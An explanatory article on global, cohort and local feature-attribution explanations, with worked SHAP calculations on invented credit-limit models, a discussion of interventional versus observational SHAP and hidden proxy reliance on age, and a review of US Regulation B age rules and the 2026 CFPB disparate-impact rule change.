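# Global, cohort and local explanations of which features a model uses

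## Features, attributions and the three levels of explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is a branch of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produces its outputs. One common kind of explanation, feature attribution, assigns each of a model's inputs a number for how much it contributed. A bank might want these numbers for every prediction its model makes, for the predictions about one group of customers, or for one customer who has complained. Researchers and software companies call these global, cohort and local explanations. The three can differ for the same model, so anyone who checks a model has to know which one they are looking at.

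### Features and the life of a model

Credit models usually work on tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per fact about the case. A public tutorial by Hall (2019) uses a table of credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005. It has 23 input variables, including each customer's credit limit, sex, education, marital status, age and monthly repayment record. A model uses these variables to predict whether the customer will default the following month.

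A feature is an input variable of a model, such as age or account balance. The target is the column that the model predicts. The same column can be a feature in one model and the target in another. For example, the credit limit is a feature in Hall's table, but it would be the target of a model that sets limits. In a later notebook on the same table, Hall (2020) warns that best practice and regulation can prohibit demographic variables, such as age, in lending models, and keeps them only for teaching.

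Features also come in different types. Age is a quantity, but education is a category, which the Taiwan table records as a number (1 for graduate school, 2 for university, 3 for high school and 4 for anything else). Some software cannot handle categories until someone splits them into yes-or-no columns, a step called one-hot encoding. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) points out that this step can rule out some explanation methods. Education may also reach the model as four inputs, each with its own attribution, although the bank thinks of it as one feature.

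Here, a model is a rule that turns a row of feature values into an output. The output need not be the final decision. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies lending, describes the usual sequence: the underwriting model estimates how likely each applicant is to repay, the lender sorts applicants into risk tiers and chooses which tiers to approve, and then the lender assigns a loan amount or credit limit using the model's assessment. Textbook examples tend to use a single model that outputs the limit directly, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A real lender that finds something odd in its credit limits would have to check the steps after the model as well as the model itself.

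Developers usually divide a model's life into stages. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit past records whose results the developers know. In validation, the developers test the model on records it did not train on, to check whether it has learned something general or only fitted the quirks of the training data (overfitting). In production, the model makes predictions about real people, and somebody acts on those predictions.

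Banks use the word "validation" more broadly. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes it as checking whether a model is conceptually sound and produces valid outcomes, and monitoring it over time, so validation continues for as long as the model is in use. In the scheme of explanation levels that follows, validation has the narrower sense of a test between training and release.

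### From two levels to three

The older literature describes two levels of explanation, global and local. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) says that a global explanation, or "model explanation", describes how the model works overall, while a local explanation, or "instance explanation", deals with a particular input and its output. It also says that local explanations are less overwhelming for novices and useful for investigating edge cases. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) finds the same two levels in surveys from 2017 onwards.

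The split between local and global explanations is still in everyday use. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) applies it to models that read tissue images. A local method identifies the features responsible for one prediction, while a global method might rank the features that consistently influence tumour classification across a patient population. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* uses the same two types. Its local explanations measure how far each feature moved one prediction from a baseline prediction, and its global explanations often aggregate those local values over the whole dataset.

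*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a more formal version. An explanation of a model f on a region A of its possible inputs is a second model, T, that is simple and closely approximates f on A. The explanation is global if A is the whole region in which people mean to use f, and local if A contains only the inputs within some distance r of one particular case.

This definition fits methods that approximate the complicated model with a simple one. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It makes many slightly altered copies of one case, collects the original model's prediction for each, fits a simple model (often a linear one) to the results, and uses that simple model's coefficients to identify the important features. Attribution methods such as SHAP, discussed below, don't need a simple model, but the idea of a region still applies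 to them. A can also be a region of intermediate size, such as all customers under 30, which the two-level scheme leaves out.

*Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) credits Ahmad and colleagues (2018) with the idea of "cohort-specific" interpretability, which focuses on subgroups of a population. Sokol and Flach then included three levels of explanation in their checklist of properties that any explanation method should declare. In their checklist, a local explanation covers a single data point or prediction, a cohort explanation covers either some of the cases in the data or one region of the model's "decision space", and a global explanation covers the whole model.

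Including regions of the decision space lets us define a cohort by what the model does, as well as by who the customers are. "Everyone under 30" is a cohort, and so is "everyone whom the model wrongly flagged as a likely defaulter". The 2022 survey on language generation mentions false positives as one such group.

The middle level has no settled name. A Society of Actuaries page on interpreting models uses the term "cluster explainability", and research papers also use "regional", "subgroup" or "meso-level" explanation.

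The healthcare paper records an objection that cohort explanations don't need a third level. If the subgroup is treated as a population of its own, a cohort explanation is a global explanation of that population. If the explanations of the subgroup's individual members are collected, it is a set of local explanations. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) accepts something close to this, but treats cohort explanation as a spectrum with global and local explanations at its ends. The user sets an expected number of cohorts. With one cohort, the method can return a global explanation, and with as many cohorts as cases, it returns local ones. Using more cohorts makes the explanation longer but more faithful to each case.

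The objection seems correct as a point about classification, but it leaves out a decision that only the middle level requires. "All predictions" and "this prediction" define themselves. A cohort does not, and somebody has to choose it. That is reason enough to keep the third name, and the definitions are then short:

- A **global explanation** states how much each feature contributes across all of a model's predictions.
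- A **cohort explanation** makes the same statement for a defined group of cases.
- A **local explanation** states how much each feature contributed to one prediction.

### Levels and stages

Many practitioners know the scheme in the version by Aparna Dhinakaran, co-founder and chief product officer of Arize AI, which sells software for monitoring machine learning models. Dhinakaran first posted it as *What Are Global, Cohort and Local Model Explainability?*, which Makai, who runs an index of company blogs, dates to 21 September 2021. Only the introduction remains at that address, but a full text is online as Dhinakaran (2023), *Explainability Across the ML Lifecycle*. arc42, a site about software quality, quotes all three definitions and credits them to the online publication Towards Data Science.

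Dhinakaran's definitions are close to those of Sokol and Flach, but the article also pairs each level with a stage in the model's lifecycle.

| Level | Cases it covers | Paired stage | Typical use in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | All predictions | Training | Checking what the model has learned to depend on |
| Cohort | A defined group | Validation | Finding out why the model does badly for some customers |
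| Local | One prediction | Production | Finding out why the model rejected a loan applicant |

During training, a model builder often adds many features at once and sees a performance score improve. A global explanation helps show which features brought the improvement and whether the model still behaves as it did in its previous version. Colleagues outside the technical team also tend to want global explanations, for instance when a marketing department asks what makes customers leave.

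For validation, Dhinakaran suggests comparing the features that drive predictions in a group where the model performs well with those in a group where it performs poorly. In one credit-score model, for example, the most important feature for users under 30 is "charges", which does not rank first overall. Dhinakaran adds that the right response to such a finding is sometimes to split the model into several.

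Individual predictions start to matter in production, because customers and auditors ask about them. Dhinakaran says a production team needs global and cohort explanations as well as local ones, since investigating one odd prediction can reveal a whole group of customers whom the model treats in the same odd way.

Dhinakaran also warns that a team with local explanations does not automatically have global or cohort ones. One customer's attributions reveal very little about the other customers. But SHAP can build global and cohort explanations from values for single cases, as Dhinakaran says later in the article. A team with attributions for all its customers can average them across everyone or within any group, though Dhinakaran notes that computing them can take a lot of resources.

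The pairing is a sensible account of when each question tends to come up, but it is not a technical constraint. Computing an attribution requires a model and some cases, and a team has both at every stage, so a builder can examine one strange prediction during training. The article supports the pairing with examples, but has no measurements to show that teams who follow it catch more faults.

Arize AI also has a commercial interest in claiming that production needs all three levels of explanation, because it sells a product that supports them. *Machine Learning Observability 101* (2021) describes the company as an early leader in its field that tracks billions of predictions a day. Its buyer's guide, *ML Observability Checklist*, lists support for all three levels among the things a customer should look for in a monitoring product. The claim therefore depends on the arguments for it. The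 definitions are better supported, because academic researchers had published nearly the same ones before Arize adopted them.

### The credit-limit example

Dhinakaran's main example is a model that decides what credit limit a bank should give a new cardholder. If the model relies extremely heavily on age, it may set limits too low for some younger customers who could carry more and too high for some older customers whose income no longer supports them, even though age may well be a strong predictor of whether people can repay large bills. According to the article, a global explanation would show that age is a primary feature before the model goes live, and the bank could then work out which groups of customers this affects.

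The example is hypothetical, has no numbers and names only one feature, age. Neither the 2023 text nor the undated version that Arize AI now hosts mentions account balance or any other feature that the model should have used instead. The problem is much easier to see when there are two features to compare, so the model below adds account balance. That model and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

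The bank in the illustration has two facts about each customer: whether they are 30 or over, and whether their account balance is high or low. Of its customers, 80% are 30 or over and 20% are under 30. Half of each age group has a high balance. The model assigns these limits, in thousands of dollars:

| Customer | Share of all customers | Credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 or over, high balance | 40% | 10 |
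| 30 or over, low balance | 40% | 4 |
| Under 30, high balance | 10% | 2 |
| Under 30, low balance | 10% | 2 |

The average limit is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.

For customers aged 30 or over, the model sets a higher limit when there is more money in the account, which is roughly what one would expect of a bank. For customers under 30, the balance makes no difference. A 25-year-old with a high balance gets a limit of 2, while a 50-year-old with a low balance gets 4. This is a small-scale version of the fault in Dhinakaran's example, except that we can't tell whether 2 is too low for the 25-year-old, because the table of limits doesn't include what that person could repay.

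Exactly half of each age group has a high balance, so a customer's age carries no information about their balance. Real features are rarely this independent. Older people often have more savings, for example, and a model can then use one feature as a proxy for the other. The constructed model leaves out this correlation to keep the first calculation simple.

### Computing an attribution with SHAP

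An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature moved one prediction away from a reference value. The most common method for computing attributions is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payout is the gap between the prediction and the average prediction. AWS, whose cloud service includes an implementation, describes the result as an importance value for each feature in a particular prediction.

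The model gives a limit of 10 to a customer aged 30 or over with a high balance. The average limit over all customers is 6, which leaves a gap of 4 to divide between age and balance.

Suppose someone has to guess a customer's limit and learns the customer's features one at a time. Before learning any, their best guess is the average, 6. They first learn that the customer is 30 or over. Half of the customers in this age group have a high balance and get 10, and half have a low balance and get 4, so the guess rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Age has added 1. They then learn that the balance is high, and the guess rises to 10, so balance has added 3.

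The amounts attributed to age and balance depend on which one the guesser learns first. Suppose they start with the balance, which is high. Of customers with high balances, 80% are 30 or over and get 10, and 20% are under 30 and get 2. The guess rises from 6 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so balance adds 2.4. Learning the age then raises the guess to 10, so age adds 1.6.

Both orders account for the whole gap but divide it differently, and there is no good reason to prefer one to the other. SHAP averages the two divisions.

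| Order | Added by age | Added by balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age first | 7 − 6 = 1 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 4 |
| Balance first | 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 | 8.4 − 6 = 2.4 | 4 |
| SHAP value (average) | **+1.3** | **+2.7** | **4** |

So for this customer, age gets +1.3 and balance gets +2.7, or $1,300 and $2,700 of the $4,000 by which the limit exceeds the average. As Arize AI's *Interpreting & Analyzing Feature Importance Values* explains, SHAP values take the units of whatever the model predicts. They can also be negative, and for a customer whose limit is below the average, they add up to a negative number.

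The two orders disagree because the features interact. A high balance affects this model's output only if the customer is 30 or over. Age adds 1 when it comes first and balance adds 2.4 when it comes first, for a total of 3.4. The remaining 0.6 comes from having both, and is credited to whichever feature comes second. Averaging over the orders gives each feature half of it, so age gets 1.3 and balance gets 2.7. The equal split is a convention about fairness and can't be found by inspecting the model.

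With more features the procedure is the same, only longer. Write v(S) for the average prediction when the features in a set S have this customer's values and all the others vary as they do among customers in general. In the example, v of the empty set is 6, v(age) is 7, v(balance) is 8.4 and v(age, balance) is 10. For a model with n features, the SHAP value of feature i is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

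where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the guess once the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two features it is one half each time, as in the table.

Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) describes the same calculation in words, saying that SHAP assigns each feature its average marginal contribution across all possible subsets of features. With three or more features this is a weighted average, though the wording could be read as giving every subset equal weight. If the bank added income to its model, the three features could be ordered in six ways. Age would come first in two orders and last in two, so the subset with no other features and the subset with both other features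 would each get a weight of one third. Age would come second once after balance and once after income, so each of those subsets would get a weight of one sixth.

The amount of work grows quickly with the number of features. A model that used all 23 variables in Hall's table would have 23! possible orders, a 23-digit number. A feature's contribution depends only on which features came before it, not on their order, so it is enough to know v(S) for every possible set. But there are still more than eight million sets, and each v(S) is an average over many predictions. Software therefore either uses the internal structure of certain kinds of model or estimates the values from a sample.

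The calculation depends on two choices. The first is the comparison population, the set of cases whose average prediction serves as the reference value. Documentation often calls it the background data or the baseline. Here it is all the bank's customers, and the starting guess of 6 and the averages of 7 and 8.4 are computed from it. A different comparison population would give the same customer different attributions, with no change to the model. The second choice is how to vary the unknown features. This hardly matters in the constructed model, because age and balance are unrelated, but when features correlate there is more than one reasonable method, and different methods give different results.

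A SHAP value applies to one prediction, so the calculation above is a local explanation. To get a global or cohort explanation, analysts usually repeat the calculation for many cases and average each feature's SHAP values, ignoring their signs. This average is called the mean absolute SHAP value.

The +1.3 is age's share of the difference between this customer's limit and the average customer's, and most of the bank's customers are already 30 or over. But if the same customer, with the same high balance, were under 30, the table of limits shows that the limit would drop from 10 to 2. That loss of 8 is about six times the attribution.

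## Relying on a feature, and when reliance is hidden or improper

The loss of 8 comes from comparing a customer with a younger one, under 30, who has the same balance. People who ask whether a model relies on age usually mean this comparison, not the comparison with the average customer that produced the +1.3. We can therefore say that a model relies on a feature if changing that feature's value, with the other inputs held fixed, changes the model's output.

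A model can rely on a feature more for some customers than for others. In the constructed model, being under 30 would lower the limit of a customer with a low balance by only 2. One case in which the limit changes when only age changes proves that the model relies on age. Proving that it doesn't is harder, because a tester would have to try every combination of the other inputs.

### Reliance, accuracy and proxies

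People also call a feature "important" when they mean something other than reliance. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2020) gives three reasons a feature can matter: changing it has a causal effect, changing it moves the model's predictions a lot, or the model would be less accurate without it. A feature can be important in one of these senses and unimportant in the others.

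A feature that a model relies on affects its predictions but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. An overfitted model, for example, can rely on features that make its predictions worse on new cases. To find out whether age makes the credit-limit model more accurate, the bank would need records of who repaid, which attributions don't contain.

A model may rely heavily on a feature even if retraining without that feature hardly reduces accuracy. Suppose the bank retrains its model without age and accuracy hardly drops, because the length of a customer's credit history carries most of the same information. The old model may still be taking $8,000 off young customers' limits because of their age. Mase and colleagues say that an explanation of a decision should use only the deployed model.

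Credit history in that example is a proxy, a feature that carries information about another feature. Once the bank deletes the age column, the model has no age input to change while watching the output. The model can still give younger people lower limits, because people with short credit histories are often young. So information about age can reach the output of a model that does not rely on age directly.

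### How reliance stays hidden

Reliance on a feature is hidden when the explanation in use does not show it. The simplest cause is averaging. If a feature strongly affects the model's predictions for a few customers and barely affects the rest, its average importance across all customers can be small. Proxies are another cause, and a worked example follows below.

People can also miss a model's reliance on a feature when they don't compare the model with alternatives. Suppose every customer of 30 or over in the bank's training records had a high balance and every customer under 30 had a low one. One model gives 10 to anyone 30 or over and 4 to everybody else. Another gives 10 for a high balance and 4 for a low one. The two models make identical predictions on those records, so they score the same there on any measure of accuracy. They disagree only about customers who break the pattern, such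 as a 25-year-old with a high balance.

Real features rarely match this perfectly, but strong correlation creates a similar problem. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that many different models may represent the same data equally well. They discuss Lasso, which fits linear models using few features and tends to pick only some from each correlated group. Mase and colleagues add that when an algorithm uses two correlated features very unequally, it becomes unpredictable which of them an interventional method (defined below) will rank as important.

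An accurate explanation of the age-based model would show that it relies on age, but not that the bank could have had the same accuracy without using age. If the bank had got the balance-based model instead, an accurate explanation this month would show no reliance on age, but next month's retrained version might switch to age. The only remedy is to train several models and compare them.

### A model that never reads age

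Now suppose the bank replaces its model with one that reads only the account balance. A customer with a high balance gets a limit of 10 and a customer with a low balance gets 4. Age and balance are now correlated. As before, 80% of customers are 30 or over, but 60% of them have a high balance, compared with 10% of customers under 30. (This model and its customers are fictitious too.)

The average limit for customers aged 30 or over is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. For customers under 30 it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The average over everyone is 0.8 × 7.6 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 7. Younger customers get $3,000 less on average, even though changing only a customer's age would never change their limit.

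A customer under 30 with a low balance has a limit of 4, which is 3 below the average. SHAP divides that −3 between age and balance using four numbers, three of which are easy to find. The average prediction is 7 when neither feature is known. Once the balance is known to be low, the prediction is 4, whether or not the age is also known.

The remaining number is v(age), the average prediction when we know that the customer is under 30 but don't know their balance. There are two ways to fill in the missing balance:

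- Breaking the link between the features means drawing the balance from all customers, whatever their age. Half of them have a high balance, so v(age) is 7.
- Keeping the link means drawing the balance only from customers under 30. Only 10% of them have a high balance, so v(age) is 4.6.

If the analyst breaks the link between age and balance, age adds nothing in either order and balance contributes the whole −3. If the analyst keeps the link, the order matters. With age first, age adds 4.6 − 7 = −2.4 and balance adds 4 − 4.6 = −0.6. With balance first, balance adds −3 and age adds 0. SHAP averages each feature's contributions over the two orders.

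| Method | v(age) | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the link | 7 | **0** | **−3** |
| Keeping the link | 4.6 | **−1.2** | **−1.8** |

Chen and colleagues call the values interventional when the analyst breaks the link between features and observational when the analyst keeps it. Other researchers call them "marginal" and "conditional", respectively. The two methods agree when features are independent, as in the bank's earlier model.

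Interventional SHAP gives age a value of 0 in the local explanation for every customer of this bank, so age also averages 0 over any cohort and over all customers. Balance gets +3 for each customer with a high balance and −3 for each customer with a low one, so its mean absolute SHAP value is 3 for the whole bank, for the under-30s and for everyone else. The importance charts for these three groups are therefore the same (balance 3, age 0), although the average limits of the two age groups differ by 3.

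The interventional values still show the gap, in the signs of the balance attributions. If an analyst averages the signed attributions within each age group, customers under 30 get −2.4 and customers of 30 or over get +0.6, a difference of exactly 3. This requires the customers' ages, which a lender that has deleted the age column may no longer have.

Observational SHAP does flag age, giving it −1.2 for every customer under 30 and +0.3 for every older one. But these values differ by 1.5, only half of the real gap, because SHAP gives age and balance equal credit for the information they share. The values can also mislead individual customers. A 25-year-old with a high balance gets a limit of 10, the highest the bank offers, but still has a value of −1.2 for age.

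### True to the model or true to the data

The disagreement over these two methods goes back to the original SHAP paper. Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP values using averages that preserve the dependence between features. These averages are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them by treating the features as independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this approximation should have been the definition.

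They distinguish a fact about a person from the number entered into a program. A person's age and savings may be connected in the world, but the program's output depends only on the numbers it receives. To find out what one number does, an experimenter should set it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. With an observational average, learning that a person is young changes the savings we expect them to have, so the calculation attributes the effect of savings to age.

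Janzing and colleagues give the example of a model that has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and outputs the first. In the data the second input always equals the first. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above average. Observational SHAP gives ¼ to each input, although the model ignores the second. So a nonzero observational value doesn't show that the model depends on the feature. Janzing and colleagues wanted to discourage researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the observational averages. They note that the part of the SHAP software that handles tree-based models had already switched to the interventional method.

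Breaking the link can also create unrealistic cases, because it combines values from different people. Mase and colleagues give the examples of a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than their diastolic pressure and a person born after their own graduation. Training data contain few if any such cases, so a model's outputs for them are unreliable, and interventional SHAP includes those outputs in its averages. This doesn't affect the explanation of the bank's balance-only model, which ignores age. But for a model that used both features, the calculation would include far more wealthy young customers than the bank has ever had.

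A second argument for keeping the link concerns hidden reliance. Redlining is the practice of denying credit to particular neighbourhoods on a discriminatory basis. If a redlining algorithm doesn't use a protected characteristic such as race, interventional SHAP always gives that characteristic a value of zero. Mase and colleagues propose cohort Shapley to detect when an algorithm infers such a characteristic indirectly.

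Cohort Shapley uses only data from real customers. For each feature, the analyst decides which customers count as similar to the one in question, then averages the model's predictions over those who are similar on age, on balance, on both or on neither. For the bank's young customer with a low balance, these averages are 4.6, 4, 4 and 7, so the result is the same as for observational SHAP. The method even works for a variable missing from the model's training data. Despite its name, it produces a local explanation, since it uses groups of similar people to explain one prediction.

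Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, argue that the choice between interventional and observational values depends on what the analyst wants to know, so neither is right in general. They call interventional values "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data", and support their argument with three experiments.

The first used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and then set up to ten features to their average values in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the observational one. This was close to inevitable. In a linear model, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is β(x − μ), where β is the feature's weight, x is the applicant's value and μ is the average value, and setting the feature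 to its average removes exactly that amount. The experiment therefore confirms that interventional values describe how the model responds to its inputs, but it can't show that they are better for other purposes. (One of the features was age, which no applicant can set to the average.)

Observational values did better in a test on gene activity in patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response from 40 genes picked at random out of 1,000, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist using such a ranking cares more about the disease than about the model, and a gene that Lasso dropped in favour of a correlated neighbour may be the one worth studying.

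The remaining experiment is the closest to the bank's problem. It used health survey data on 25,535 people and a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model does not use body mass index (BMI), so interventional SHAP gives BMI no importance. Observational SHAP gives it some, because BMI correlates with features the model does use. Chen and colleagues suggest using this difference to detect a model that depends on a sensitive feature its developers excluded, though they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for the excluded one.

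*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the answer depend on why the features correlate. The unknown features respond to a change in the known one only if there is a causal path from it to them. If people save more as they get older, then age affects the limit through the balance, and our young customer's age gets −1.2, as with observational SHAP. If some third factor produced the correlation, age gets 0, as with interventional SHAP. This is appealing in principle, but the analyst has to know what causes the correlation, which usually can't be determined from the data alone.

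Researchers have not settled this question. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it a source of controversy and runs both methods on US census data. For reliance as defined here, interventional SHAP is the better choice, because a feature that the model ignores always gets zero. That zero is a problem when looking for proxies, because it hides the feature's correlation with others that the model uses. If an analyst computes both versions and age gets zero only in the interventional one, then age correlates with something the model uses. It is easier to measure the gap between the two age groups without SHAP, by comparing their average limits.

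Neither version shows whether balance is a stand-in for age or a legitimate reason in itself. Most people would expect a bank to look at balances. It is useful to check whether balance predicts repayment among customers of the same age. If it does, the bank has a reason to use it that has nothing to do with age. If balance predicts repayment only because it differs between younger and older customers, it is a stand-in for age.

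### When a US lender may use age

Whether reliance on age is a fault depends on a standard outside the model. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on several grounds, including age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B, where *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* generally bans lenders from taking an applicant's age into account, with some exceptions.

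The main exception allows credit scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" to use age to predict creditworthiness, as long as they do not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines "elderly" as 62 or older. Elderly applicants must fare at least as well as younger ones, and if the system awards points by age band, they must get at least as many points as applicants in the most favoured younger band.

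The regulation calls every other system "judgmental". BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains that this includes automated systems that fail the test of statistical soundness, and that the test matters only for lenders who want to use age. In a judgmental system, a lender may consider age only to assess something else about the particular applicant. For example, a short employment record means less if the applicant is young and has just entered the job market. A blanket limit of 2 for everyone under 30 would not qualify.

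The bank's original model, which uses age, treats a 65-year-old exactly like a 40-year-old with the same balance, so it satisfies the condition about elderly applicants. It disadvantages people under 30, but that condition does not protect them. If the bank can show that the model is statistically sound, this part of Regulation B permits the model's reliance on age, even though that reliance looks like a fault. The bank may still regard it as one, because the bank could be turning away good business from young people with money in their accounts.

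Dhinakaran's version of the example includes a second complaint, that some older customers get limits their income no longer supports. The bank can't fix this by scoring people lower for being over 62. It may consider how much income they have and how likely it is to continue, but it may not discount that income because it comes from a pension.

Regulation B also covers lenders who use different scorecards for different ages. The official commentary gives the example of one card for applicants in their twenties or younger and another for everyone else. The second card covers a wide age range that includes the elderly, so the CFPB does not treat this system as scoring age. If a lender instead puts elderly applicants on a card with a narrower age range, the system scores age, and the lender must make sure that age does not count against elderly applicants as a class.

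Splitting a model into separate scorecards can also hide its reliance on a feature. The bank could rebuild its original model as two cards. The card for customers of 30 or over would give 10 for a high balance and 4 for a low one, and the card for younger customers would give everybody 2. Every customer would get the same limit as before, but neither card would have age as an input, so neither card's SHAP values would include one for age. Age would affect the limit only through the step that assigns customers to cards. Splitting a model is sometimes a sensible response when it serves a group badly, as Dhinakaran suggests, but an analyst then needs to treat the cards and the assignment step as one model.

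The condition about elderly applicants depends on whether age raises or lowers a score, and a ranking by mean absolute SHAP omits that information. At a hypothetical bank, 20% of customers are 62 or older. One model adds $1,000 to their credit limits, and another subtracts $1,000. For the first model, interventional SHAP gives age +$800 for each elderly customer and −$200 for everyone else. For the second, the signs are reversed. The mean absolute value is 0.2 × 800 + 0.8 × 200 = $320 in both cases, so age has the same importance in the lawful model and the unlawful one.

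Keeping the signs is not enough, because positive and negative values can cancel when averaged over everyone. Mase and colleagues note that the total can even be zero. They avoid this by squaring the differences, but squaring discards the direction again.

Even a positive SHAP value for an elderly applicant's age doesn't prove compliance. Suppose a scoring system gives 0 points to applicants under 30, 10 points to those aged 30 to 61 and 8 points to those aged 62 or over, and these bands contain 20%, 60% and 20% of applicants. The average is 7.6 points, so an elderly applicant's age gets +0.4. But they still get 2 points fewer than the most favoured younger band, which the regulation forbids. SHAP misses this because it compares applicants with the average rather than with the most favoured younger group. A tester can check compliance directly by replacing each elderly applicant's age with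 a series of younger ages, keeping the other inputs fixed, and seeing whether the score ever rises.

### Proxies after the 2026 rule change

Until recently, Regulation B also recognised claims of disparate impact, in which a practice that ignores a protected characteristic still hurts one group more. This differs from disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of the characteristic. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) quotes the old wording, known as the "effects test". A practice with a disproportionately negative impact could be unlawful without any intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with a less unequal impact.

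The effects test could cover cases like the bank's balance-only model. A young customer could have pointed to the $3,000 gap, and the bank could have answered that balances predict repayment. The next question would have been whether a different model could have served the bank as well with a smaller gap. The law thus gave lenders a reason to compare equally accurate models, which they often don't do otherwise.

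On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule, effective 21 July, that removed the effects test from Regulation B, which now states that the act does not provide for one. Neutral criteria are unlawful only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The rule does not affect the permission to use age in a sound scoring system, because that permission comes from the act itself.

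Under the CFPB's position, the balance-only model's gap alone doesn't violate federal rules on credit discrimination. The bank would be liable if it had chosen balance to keep young people's limits down. SHAP values can't show whether it did, because they depend only on the model and its data, which don't record why a developer chose a feature.

The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the act, which forbids discrimination because of age and other characteristics but, in the agency's view, has no language about effects. It also worries that the effects test leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies, and burdens developers of AI models that could expand access to credit. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed.

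The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replies that the Supreme Court examined the same phrase, "on the basis of", in the employment case that established the effects test, and that federal agencies had agreed since 1994 that the test applied to credit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this act allows disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have accepted such claims under it, and two more have assumed without deciding that they are available, but the CFPB objects that none of these decisions analyses the act's text closely.

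Some opposing comments argued that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when a machine learning model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that lenders remain liable for proxies and pretexts, and that any remaining gap is a choice Congress made. That answer does not address the most likely case, in which a training algorithm finds a proxy that nobody intended it to use. Lenders also asked the agency to confirm that statistical imbalances alone can't prove intentional discrimination, but it left that question to the courts.

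Two lawsuits are challenging the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule is in force while the case continues. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog on consumer finance law, reports that the last brief is due on 12 January 2027 and predicts an appeal whichever side wins. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from NCLC, which helps to represent them. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

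Disparate-impact claims remain available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, but that does not help a young person with a low card limit, because the Act covers credit only when it is connected with housing and does not prohibit age discrimination. In an earlier post that welcomed the new rule, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expected the largest effects in areas such as credit cards, personal loans and car finance.

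State law may still cover such cases. New Jersey has adopted regulations that expressly apply disparate impact to lending, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says that courts and agencies in New York and Illinois have read their states' laws the same way. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. The firm also points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the federal act, because courts don't have to defer to the CFPB's reading of it. A bank that lends in several states therefore has a legal reason to compare average limits by age, even when its importance charts show zero for age.

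## Global explanation: which features matter across all predictions

A global explanation is usually an importance chart, which ranks a model's features and gives each one a bar. The bar's length can measure how far the feature moves the model's predictions or how much it improves their accuracy. Most people call both measures "importance", but Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, uses "feature impact" for the average change in predictions when a feature is randomly removed and "feature importance" for the average change in error.

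### Averaging the attributions

Mean absolute SHAP measures influence on predictions. For n cases, the importance of feature j is

I(j) = (1/n) × Σ |φ(j, x)|

where φ(j, x) is the SHAP value of feature j for case x, and the sum runs over all n cases.

The bank's original model, which uses both age and balance, has only four kinds of customer. Repeating the earlier calculation for each of them gives these SHAP values, in thousands of dollars (the customers are still invented):

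| Customer | Share of all customers | SHAP value of age | SHAP value of balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or over, high balance | 40% | +1.3 | +2.7 |
| 30 or over, low balance | 40% | +0.7 | −2.7 |
| Under 30, high balance | 10% | −5.2 | +1.2 |
| Under 30, low balance | 10% | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| **Average with signs** | | **0** | **0** |
| **Average ignoring signs** | | **1.6** | **2.4** |

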